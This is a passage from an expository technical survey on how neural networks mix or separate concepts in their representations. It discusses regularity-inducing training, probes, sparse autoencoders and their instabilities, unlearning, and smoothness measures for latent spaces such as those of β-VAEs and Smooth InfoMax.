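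Training on more data might merge separate mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and so on, to see whether it eventually adopts symmetry, and leave the experiment to others. They point out that better answers do not show whether mechanisms have merged. GPT-4 may count animals correctly because it has one mechanism for addition, or because it has enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

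In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce. As evidence for unification, they cite the orderly curves that other researchers have found in language models for quantities such as days of the week. As evidence against it, they cite Dong and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. This drop shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that it has two mechanisms for the same task. If they are right, fracture would be worst in new areas of research, where there are few examples to learn from.

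Nick Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural networks are already clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026. Sheppard and colleagues cite it as suggesting that neural networks' representations are easier to understand than people originally thought. They reply that describing representations is different from judging their quality, and that most interpretability research only describes them. This reply does not refute Cammarata's point for someone who wants to interpret a network, because a representation that is easy to describe is useful to them even if a better one exists.

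The disagreement also affects how to interpret a failure to read a network. If networks are orderly inside, the tools are inadequate and better ones should succeed. If a network uses dozens of separate rules for addition, a correct description has to list them all, and no tool can shorten it without leaving something out. Sheppard and colleagues say researchers cannot yet tell a jumble of rules from a good representation that is merely unfamiliar, so they do not treat every unreadable representation as a bad one.

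### Training a network to have regular units

Sheppard and colleagues also tried to produce unified representations by gradient descent. Their method adds a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, to the training of the first. The organizer is an autoencoder with a very small code. Its input is the activation map of one hidden unit, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and it tries to reconstruct the map. The main network then minimises

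task error + λ × the organizer's average reconstruction error

so it has to do its task with units whose maps the organizer can compress. Because of the rescaling, the main network cannot reduce the penalty simply by making its activations smaller. The weight λ starts at zero and rises gradually, which gives the network time to begin learning the task.

The organizer trains at the same time, and if it learned to reconstruct even the most irregular maps, the pressure on those maps would disappear. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it only on the activations that it already reconstructs best. For the Picbreeder butterfly, they used the best-reconstructed quarter of the pixels in each map. The organizer had to compress all 65,536 pixels into two numbers, with the help of a label for the unit's layer and type. A second version compresses a whole layer's activations on one input instead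 of one unit's activations on all inputs.

The butterfly networks trained with either version had more symmetric maps than an ordinary gradient-trained network, and some units showed the butterfly's main shape. However, they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random seed, and the networks shown are successful examples.

More regular maps do not show that the mechanisms are unified. The gradient-trained skull is a symmetric map, but the network that draws it handles the two sides separately. The same could be true of a symmetric map in a hidden layer. Many units in the network trained on single-unit maps were also redundant. Weight sweeps would be a better test, because if a network represents a butterfly's wings together, they should stay symmetric when a weight changes.

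Sheppard and colleagues' numerical evidence comes from grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted as having generalised when it answered at least 99% of the other half correctly. The median number of steps to generalise, over eight runs, was 98,000 with weight decay alone and 8,000 with the best organizer.

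The organizer that compressed attention weights was the most successful. These weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in the sequence. The table gives the median number of steps for all four kinds and for two controls. One control organizer trained on all activations instead of the best-reconstructed ones, and the other kept its random initial weights.

| What the organizer compresses | Trained on the best-reconstructed activations | Trained on all activations | Untrained |
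|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit across many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs generalised |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

An organizer with random weights, which has learned nothing about regularity, still helped considerably when it compressed a whole layer. For a layer's attention weights, it reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while selective training reduced it to 13,000. The untrained organizer even did better than one trained on all activations. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that forcing every problem through the same two numbers may be useful in itself, because it encourages the network to treat all problems alike. But for single attention weights, the untrained organizer usually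 prevented the network from generalising within the limit of 150,000 steps, so the large gain there depended on what the organizer had learned.

The twelvefold speed-up counts only the main network's training steps, and each step takes more computation because the organizer is trained too. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the organizers by trial and error, but chose the baseline's weight decay partly because it made the network generalise reliably at around 100,000 steps. Tuning the baseline for speed might have reduced the speed-up.

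Without weight decay, the organizer that compressed single attention weights reduced the median number of steps to generalise from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of its eight runs did not generalise within the four-million-step limit. All eight runs with neither weight decay nor an organizer eventually generalised. So ordinary gradient descent can find a solution that works on unseen problems, at least in a small, closed domain where half of all possible cases are available for training. The accuracy figures do not show whether that solution uses one mechanism or several.

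The version that compresses a single unit's activations needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for text. The version that works on whole layers doesn't need this, but Sheppard and colleagues have so far applied it only to small networks.

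## What mixed units do to the methods for reading a network

Attempts to interpret a trained network often begin with single units. A researcher can collect the inputs that activate a unit most, construct an artificial input that activates it even more, switch the unit off, or vary its activation and watch the output. All four methods correctly identify size as what the first unit of the aligned disc code represents, but each can fail when units are mixed.

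### Inputs that activate a unit strongly

The second unit of the pentagon is h₂ = 0.95 lamp + 0.59 dog − 0.59 boat − 0.95 temple. If each object appears in about 50 of a thousand pictures, the ten pictures that activate the unit most all contain a lamp. Two or three might also contain a dog, which would look like a coincidence. A person would label the unit "lamp" and never learn that a dog alone gives it a value of 0.59. In a collection without lamps, the same unit would look like a dog detector.

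*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this dependence on the data in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date, and among sentences from novels, to those that described people taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

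The inputs that activate random directions most strongly look about as coherent as those for neurons. Both of the study's judges found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions and 20 of 25 neurons, but for only four of 29 random sets of sentences. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of BERT's latent space. Similar sentences have similar codes, and each data set occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The researchers recommend testing on several data sets, which would reveal the dogs in the pentagon example if one of the data sets had few lamps.

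### Synthetic inputs

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's value. Suppose we restrict the search to pictures of discs. For the aligned size unit, the search ends at the largest disc, with whatever brightness it started from. After a rotation by any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the first unit increases with both size and brightness, so the search ends at the largest, brightest disc. It produces the same picture at 5 degrees, when the unit depends almost entirely on size, as at 85 degrees, when it depends almost entirely on brightness.

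In a real image classifier, the search can also end at an image unlike any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this by adding a small circuit to a network, with one unit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The circuit's output copies a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images, so feature visualisation produces a donut for a unit that detects feathers in photographs. When they used such circuits to alter the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

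Nobody is likely to build such a circuit by accident, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. If several mechanisms feed a unit, the search may maximise the unit's response through one that photographs rarely activate.

### Switching a unit off or varying it

Ablating a unit means fixing its value, usually at zero, to see what changes. The first rotated unit was 0.47 for all three discs in the earlier table. Setting it to zero makes each disc 0.44 smaller and 0.16 dimmer. The dimmest disc's brightness falls to −1.16, which is off the scale, so the decoder's output is unpredictable. Ablation does not fully remove size either, because the second unit still carries some information about it.

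Ablating a unit gives stranger results under superposition. If we set the pentagon's second unit to zero and read the objects with the same bias as before, tables are unaffected, while lamps and temples disappear. A lone dog now gives a reading of 0.35 for both dog and boat. Someone who tested the ablation only on pictures of lamps would conclude that the unit represents lamps.

Varying a unit while watching the decoder's output shows the unit's effect from one starting point, and the effect may differ from another. If we hold the pentagon's first unit at 0.31 and raise the second from −0.95 to 0.95, a temple turns into a lamp. With the first at −0.81, raising the second from −0.59 to 0.59 turns a boat into a dog. In the rotated disc code, the effect is at least the same from every starting point.

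### A measured cost in unlearning

Side effects like these matter when someone wants to change one thing in a network. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests whether unlearning does more damage to the knowledge meant to be preserved when that knowledge is entangled with the knowledge being removed.

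Researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and treated biology, about 3.7% of the training text, as the knowledge to remove. To separate biology from the rest, they used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. During these steps, biology articles updated only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For a random tenth of the other articles, the model trained with that head and those units switched off.

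Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation by comparing the models' final-layer codes for biology and other text. The two sets of codes moved further apart on all three measures as the share of masked training grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. The first method raises the loss on biology text directly while continuing to train on other text. On unrelated topics, it did about four times as much damage to the model without masking as to the most disentangled models. The ratio was also about four for the second method, which pushes the codes of biology text in random directions, although it did very little damage to any model. For the third, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ratio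 was only 1.3 and the error ranges overlapped.

The methods received no training text for protecting knowledge of related fields such as medicine and chemistry. In those fields, the first method still showed the fourfold difference, but the results for the method that alters codes had no clear order.

This is good evidence that separating knowledge during training can make it easier to remove later, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence that entanglement is the cause because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, their training may have changed other properties of the models. One likely candidate is where the knowledge is stored, since the masking method was designed to concentrate biology in a few parameters. They also measured entanglement between whole fields of knowledge, so the result does not show how much harm mixing within single units does.

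### Reading directions instead of units

Most of these failures come from reading one unit at a time, and a critic could object that units are the wrong thing to read. In the rotated disc code, a weighted sum of the units still gives the size exactly. On this view, mixing depends on the coordinates the reader uses, and the reader can change those after training. The objection applies less easily to the unlearning result, because those algorithms change the weights without anyone reading a unit.

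The simplest way to find better coordinates is a linear probe. A researcher labels examples, records the network's code h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label. For a yes-or-no property, researchers usually use logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability. Probes can work very well on mixed codes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used them to identify a word's first letter from the codes of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The best single unit in each sparse autoencoder they compared did worse than the probes.

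Probes need labels, so they find only properties someone thought to look for. They also do not show that the network uses what they find. Suppose a network sorts discs into large and small. One of its hidden layers carries brightness, but the next layer gives brightness a weight of zero. A probe on that layer predicts brightness perfectly, although changing brightness there would have no effect on the output.

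A probe can seem to find a property that is absent from the code. For example, if larger discs in the labelled examples tend to be brighter, a probe trained on them can predict brightness from a code that contains only size. Testing on discs whose size and brightness vary independently would expose this error. To find out whether the network uses a direction, one has to change the code along it and observe the output.

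### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels, using only the codes of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard form, which has three steps:

1. The encoder turns a code h of n numbers into a longer list of m numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). The entries of z are called latents.
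2. The decoder rebuilds the code as ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction belonging to latent i. These directions make up the dictionary.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, averaged over a large number of codes.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, rewards using few latents and small values. Each dᵢ is usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

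A sparse autoencoder can have more latents (m) than the layer has units (n), so it can assign separate latents to more than n features, whereas a rotation gives only n directions. The decoder in the pentagon example has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's encoder, with five latents for two units.

The method depends on sparse features, but the disc's factors are not sparse, since every disc has a size and a brightness. Suppose the dictionary has four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular directions. The penalty term Σᵢ zᵢ averages 1.00 if the directions are size and brightness, and 0.94 if they are rotated by 45 degrees. Both dictionaries reconstruct the code perfectly, so the lower penalty leads training to the rotated one, which mixes size and brightness equally.

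### Good reconstruction without the right features

Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, give mixed results even when the features are sparse. Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder perfectly recovered four independent features in 50 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, with 3,200 features stored in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. It tested four autoencoder designs, each given the correct number of latents and sparsity.

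When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Yet all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the codes. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, also found almost perfect reconstruction in 200 runs on artificial data, but none of the runs recovered all the features.

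The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts were random. On how well a language model could describe their latents, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. The partly random versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

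These scores are weak evidence of whether an autoencoder has found the right features, but one of the partly random versions is less random than it sounds. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature.

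### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If sparse autoencoders found a network's own features, two training runs on the same codes should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two runs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

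In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between training runs with different random seeds. In a dictionary of about 33,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine seeds about 35% appeared in just one run. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent will not necessarily reappear in another run. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty above were more stable across runs than TopK ones, although TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

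The amount of training data also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one common design, only 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary.

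In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Latents that reappeared in almost every run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer's activations and predict the next word. Those that almost never reappeared had little effect and often responded to fragments of words.

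The unstable latents also lay in a similar part of the latent space across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace, which is the same ambiguity as in the rotated disc code. However, the subspace covers roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so some overlap between runs is expected.

### Latents that absorb and split concepts

Some errors come from the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words, but not on "short", which had its own latent.

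This happens because "short" always begins with S. Suppose the model represents the two properties by perpendicular directions of length 1 and adds them together. With a separate latent for each, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can produce the same sum with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favors the single latent, and the general "starts with S" latent stays off whenever the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

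They confirmed that the "short" latent had taken over the information about spelling. Ablating the latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After they removed the part of its direction along the probe for S, ablating it had almost no effect. The experiment also shows that the model used the direction the probe had found.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably reduce it. For someone monitoring a model for deception, a latent that detects deception except in a few arbitrary cases could be worse than none, because they would be reassured when it failed to activate, even in the cases it misses.

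The same arithmetic affects dictionaries of different sizes. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a dictionary of six latents needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have one latent for the combination, which reduces the penalty. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 dictionaries by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts.

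Small dictionaries are no safer, because they leave out information. When Leask and colleagues added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, which means they carried information the smaller one lacked. Others mostly duplicated what was already there. A larger dictionary therefore tends to contain more of the network's information but also more combinations, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task.

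### Curves broken into pieces

Dictionaries have particular trouble with concepts that lie along a curve. Suppose a network represents the direction θ of an object as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Four latents, one for each end of each axis, can describe every point with an average penalty of 1.27. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart can also describe every point, with an average penalty of 1.02. The penalty therefore favours breaking the circle into short arcs, each with its own latents.

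In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, the same few latents describe the whole curve. In shattering, different stretches of the curve have almost entirely separate latents. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping stretches. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, they found compact capture only within a narrow range of sparsity.

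They then examined five designs of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only those that explained at least 85% of the variance. On average, the dictionaries diluted the curves, using far more latents to represent each curve than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a temperature example in which one latent's label describes cold weather and another's describes extreme heat, and a person could guess that the two belong together.

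Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a harder case, a curve along which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 latents that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles. Many labels mention words containing "or", but none mentions rhyme or sound.

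Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup such latents by modelling which ones tend to be active together and which tend not to be. This recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They consider regrouping an unreliable workaround, since many latents respond to more than one thing.

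### What post-hoc separation leaves mixed

An alternative is to search for subspaces from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a method that gives each concept a block of several directions and limits the number of active blocks rather than the number of active latents. In an image classifier whose neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents each covered part of the range of curve orientations, one block covered the whole range. When the method was applied to DINOv3, another vision model, most blocks used two to four dimensions. These results come from the method's developers and cover only vision models, but the method addresses the main reason dictionaries break up curves.

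However, this separation applies only between blocks. The basic version selects blocks by the length of the code within each one, which a rotation inside the block does not change. One block in an image generator represents hats whose brims, crowns and orientation all vary, and the selection rule does not favour giving each of these its own axis. The blocks can therefore be disentangled from each other, in the sense of Higgins and colleagues, while the coordinates within them remain as mixed as those of the rotated disc code.

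Post-hoc methods also leave the network unchanged. A probe or dictionary can make a property readable, and the more stable latents are useful for finding features nobody thought to label. But the next layer still receives the original activations, and further training changes weights that several kinds of knowledge may share. In the fractured two-dot picture, a dictionary might find a single latent for brightness, but the network would still position each dot separately.

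## Smoothness of a latent space

Researchers use probes and dictionaries to interpret a network's code after training. Another approach is to train the network so that its code is easier to interpret. One property proposed for such a code is smoothness, which means that a small step in the code makes only a small change in the decoder's output. Someone who varies a unit in a smooth code can then get a fair idea of the whole range of outputs from a few samples. Smoothness describes how the output depends on the code, not how sensitive the code is to small changes in the input.

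### Three ways to measure it

The Lipschitz condition is the strictest definition. A decoder d satisfies it with constant L if, for any two codes h and h′,

‖d(h) − d(h′)‖ ≤ L ‖h − h′‖

A step in the code can then change the output by at most L times the step's length. A code breaks this limit if it cuts the disc's size scale in half and swaps the halves, so that a single unit stores each negative size s as s + 1 and the others as s − 1. Every size still has its own value, but moving the unit from −0.01 to 0.01 turns almost the largest disc into almost the smallest, and no L is big enough to cover the jump at zero.

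A ReLU network with finite weights always satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L, so the useful measure is the size of L, which depends on the scale of the code. If we multiply every unit by ten and divide by ten in the decoder, L falls to a tenth and the pictures stay the same. L is also determined by the steepest spot in the latent space, even if the decoder's output changes slowly everywhere else.

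The software toolkit Latte has a smoothness score that does not depend on scale. It raises one unit in equal steps and measures an attribute of the output, such as the disc's size, at each step. From these values it calculates the slope D_k over each step. Once the step lengths cancel, the score is

1 − C(D_{k+1} − D_k) / (max D − min D)

where C is by default the Lehmer mean, Σu²/Σu, an average that gives larger changes more weight. If the attribute takes the values 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 at steps of length 1, the slopes are 1, 3, 5, 7 and the score is 0.67. The values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 score 0 because the slope changes all at once, although it never exceeds 1. The Lipschitz constant would rank the two the other way round. A perfectly straight response, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, has no score at all, because the formula divides zero by zero.

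Perceptual path length is the usual measure for image generators. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced it together with StyleGAN, a network that turns a random code z into an intermediate code w and then draws an image from w. They pick two random codes, choose a random point on the path between them, take a tiny step ε along the path and compare the images before and after:

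path length = average of d(G(h_t), G(h_{t+ε})) / ε²

Here h_t is the code a fraction t of the way along the path, G is the generator and ε is 0.0001. The distance d compares the two images' codes in an image classifier, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. The formula includes ε² because d grows with the square of the change. The average covers 100,000 samples, so a few steep spots affect it much less than they affect L. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) uses the same measure but divides each path into equal intervals instead of picking points at random.

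The choice of d matters because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares paths through the latent space of StyleGAN2. Paths chosen to keep pixel changes small passed through incoherent blends of the two end images, while images along paths based on a robust classifier's features changed gradually and stayed realistic.

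A generator that draws the same picture for every code has a path length of zero, so a low path length is not always good. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a penalty that favours a fixed, non-zero change in the image for every step of a given length. On faces, the penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 with no loss of realism. On cars, it reduced the path length from 981.6 to 651.2, but the standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones worsened from 2.83 to 3.43.

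### Gaps between codes

A latent space has a gap where no input's code lies. The decoder is never trained on codes in the gap, so its output there may be meaningless even if it changes gradually. For example, the code (cos θ, sin θ) for an object's direction places all directions on a circle. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between the codes of any two opposite directions but is not the code of any direction, and a smooth decoder might draw a blur of the two there. The swapped size code, by contrast, has no gap between −1 and 1, but its output jumps at zero.

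StyleGAN's path lengths suggest that its intermediate latent space has gaps, regions that no random code z maps to. Path length between intermediate codes w averaged 234.0 when measured along whole paths, but 195.9 when measured only at their ends, which are always valid codes. For a traditional generator, which generates images directly from z, the two averages were almost equal, at 412.0 and 415.3. Karras and colleagues expected this because a straight line between two valid codes w can cross a gap, whereas the codes z cover their space by design.

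Removing gaps can also make mixing worse. Suppose the training pictures include no disc that is both very large and very dim. A code with one unit for size and one for brightness then leaves one corner of the square of possible values empty. If the code must fill the whole square, it has to bend, and its units no longer match size and brightness exactly. Karras and colleagues make this argument about faces, with long-haired men as the missing combination. They suggest that the intermediate code can be less entangled because it doesn't have to fill a fixed shape.

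### Why a variational autoencoder favours smoothness

A variational autoencoder adds noise to its latent units, so each input has a cloud of codes instead of a single point. If the decoder's output changed sharply within that cloud, the reconstruction error would rise, so training favours a decoder whose output changes slowly there.

The network could avoid this pressure by making the clouds tiny or moving them far apart, but the penalty weighted by β discourages both. This penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far each cloud is from the standard normal distribution, so it is large for clouds that are tiny or far from the origin. Training therefore tends to produce broad clouds packed around the origin, with few gaps between them.

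Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out what the noise contributes. They approximated its effect on the error, solved for the best amount of noise, and obtained an objective with no randomness in it:

½‖x − d(μ)‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖² + (β/2) log |I + JᵀJ/β|

Here μ is the centre of the input's cloud, J is the decoder's Jacobian (the table of how fast each output number changes with each unit), and the bars in the last term denote a determinant. With one unit, if the picture changes at a rate c as the unit increases, the last term is (β/2) log(1 + c²/β). With β = 1, this is 1.15 for c = 3 and 0.59 for c = 1.5. The network can halve c by doubling the scale of the code, but that quadruples the μ² term, so training balances the two terms.

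Kumar and Poole trained autoencoders on a version of this objective that requires less computation, and the generated faces were about as realistic, and as blurry, as those of a β-VAE. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, similarly replaced the noise with direct penalties on the decoder and on the size of the code. Their samples were comparable to or better than those of variational autoencoders. Both results suggest that the smoothing matters more than the randomness that usually produces it.

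Gaps in the latent space are harder to eliminate. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the codes of trained variational autoencoders rarely match the intended normal distribution, so a code sampled from that distribution can fall in a region the decoder was not trained on. They improved the generated images by fitting a new distribution to the codes after training and sampling from it instead.

Even with a perfect match, a straight path between two codes can leave the region where codes are common. Almost all codes drawn from a standard normal distribution with 512 units have a length close to 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The midpoint between two of them has a length of about 16, where practically no codes lie. The output there may still be sensible, but the penalty does not guarantee it.

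### When the penalty erases information

A larger β makes the decoder smoother partly by removing information. For example, suppose a linear variational autoencoder is trained on pictures of the discs, where size accounts for a variance of 4, brightness accounts for a variance of 1, and the two affect the picture in perpendicular directions. If the reconstruction error is half the squared distance, the best decoder for a factor with variance λ has a slope of √(λ − β). On average, its output reproduces a fraction 1 − β/λ of the factor's true variation. If β is at least λ, the output does not vary with the factor.

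| β | Decoder slope for size | Share of size kept | Decoder slope for brightness | Share of brightness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the decoder is perfectly smooth with respect to brightness because it draws every disc in the same average grey. The first factors to disappear from the code are those that change the picture least, whether or not they matter to the person reading it. So a smoothness score is only informative alongside a measure of the information the code has lost.

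### Smooth InfoMax

*Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024) adds the same noise and penalty to several layers of a network that learns from speech without labels or a decoder. It builds on Greedy InfoMax, a method that relies on neighbouring moments of speech having much in common, such as the speaker's voice. Greedy InfoMax divides the network into modules and trains each with its own loss, so the modules can train on separate machines.

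The network produces a code z_t for every 10 milliseconds of sound. From this code, each module has to pick out the true code k steps later from a set that also contains codes of random moments. It scores each candidate z_j with

f_k(z_j, z_t) = exp(z_jᵀ W_k z_t)

where W_k is a learned matrix. In Smooth InfoMax, a module outputs a mean and a variance for each unit and passes a random sample on to the next module. Its loss is

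−Σ_k E[log (f_k(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_j f_k(z_j, z_t))] + β × KL

The first part rewards recognising the true later code, for k from 1 to 10. The second is the variational autoencoder's penalty. The network has three such modules with 512 units each, followed by a noise-free module that combines information over time.

Denoodt and colleagues conjecture that the resulting latent spaces have two properties. First, codes cover the region around the origin without gaps, because each input occupies a cloud and the penalty pulls the clouds together. Second, the space is smooth with respect to the information that neighbouring moments share, so similar codes get similar scores f. They add that a decoder trained later should produce similar sounds from similar codes.

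The conjecture about smoothness is plausible for the scores, because the noise discourages scores that change steeply within a cloud. However, f also changes gradually with z_t in Greedy InfoMax, since it is the exponential of a weighted sum. The inference from smooth scores to smooth changes in sound is weaker. A variational autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the input from every part of the cloud, whereas Smooth InfoMax is trained only to recognise what comes next, and its loss does not reward keeping details that neighbouring moments do not share.

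To examine the codes, Denoodt and colleagues trained decoders on the finished modules. They used 851 short artificial recordings of syllables, such as "gi-ga-bu". In one test, they encoded "bidi" and "baga", moved in a straight line from one code to the other, and decoded the points along the way. The sound changed gradually, without jumps or nonsense. This supports both conjectures for that pair. However, they do not report a smoothness score or the same test for Greedy InfoMax, so the result does not show how much the penalty helped. In recordings decoded without interpolation, the vowels were right but the consonants were often unclear or wrong.

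They also plotted how often each unit takes each value. The units of Smooth InfoMax had regular, bell-shaped distributions, while some in Greedy InfoMax were off-centre. Such plots cannot rule out gaps in the latent space, because they show one unit at a time. If h₁ is normally distributed and h₂ equals h₁ or −h₁ at random, both units have bell-shaped distributions, but all the codes lie on two crossing lines.

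Another test changed only the N units that differed most between two recordings and measured how far the decoded sound still was from the target. The reported values are consistent with percentages of the original difference, although the printed formula would divide by zero if nothing changed. In the third module, changing 64 of the 512 units left 28% of the difference in Smooth InfoMax and 81% in Greedy InfoMax. Greedy InfoMax needed 256 units to get down to 32%. On LibriSpeech, a collection of real recordings, changing 64 units left 52% in Smooth InfoMax and 66% in Greedy InfoMax.

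Denoodt and colleagues treat this as a proxy for disentanglement, but it measures how few units hold the information, not whether each unit holds one factor. Two active units that both mix vowel and speaker would still score very well. The penalty may just have switched off many units, as it switches off brightness in the linear example. A person still benefits from having fewer units to examine.

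It costs some accuracy. The table compares simple classifiers trained on the finished networks' codes.

| Task | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, artificial speech | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Syllables, artificial speech | 50.0% | 44.5% |
| Speakers, LibriSpeech | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Phones (individual speech sounds), LibriSpeech | 61.8% | 60.2% |

The loss was largest for syllables, which depend on consonants. The smaller losses on LibriSpeech may be partly due to a weaker penalty (β = 0.001 instead of 0.01). Losses were larger in the early layers than in the final results. In a separate test on the first module alone, speaker identification accuracy fell from 88.3% to 68.4%.

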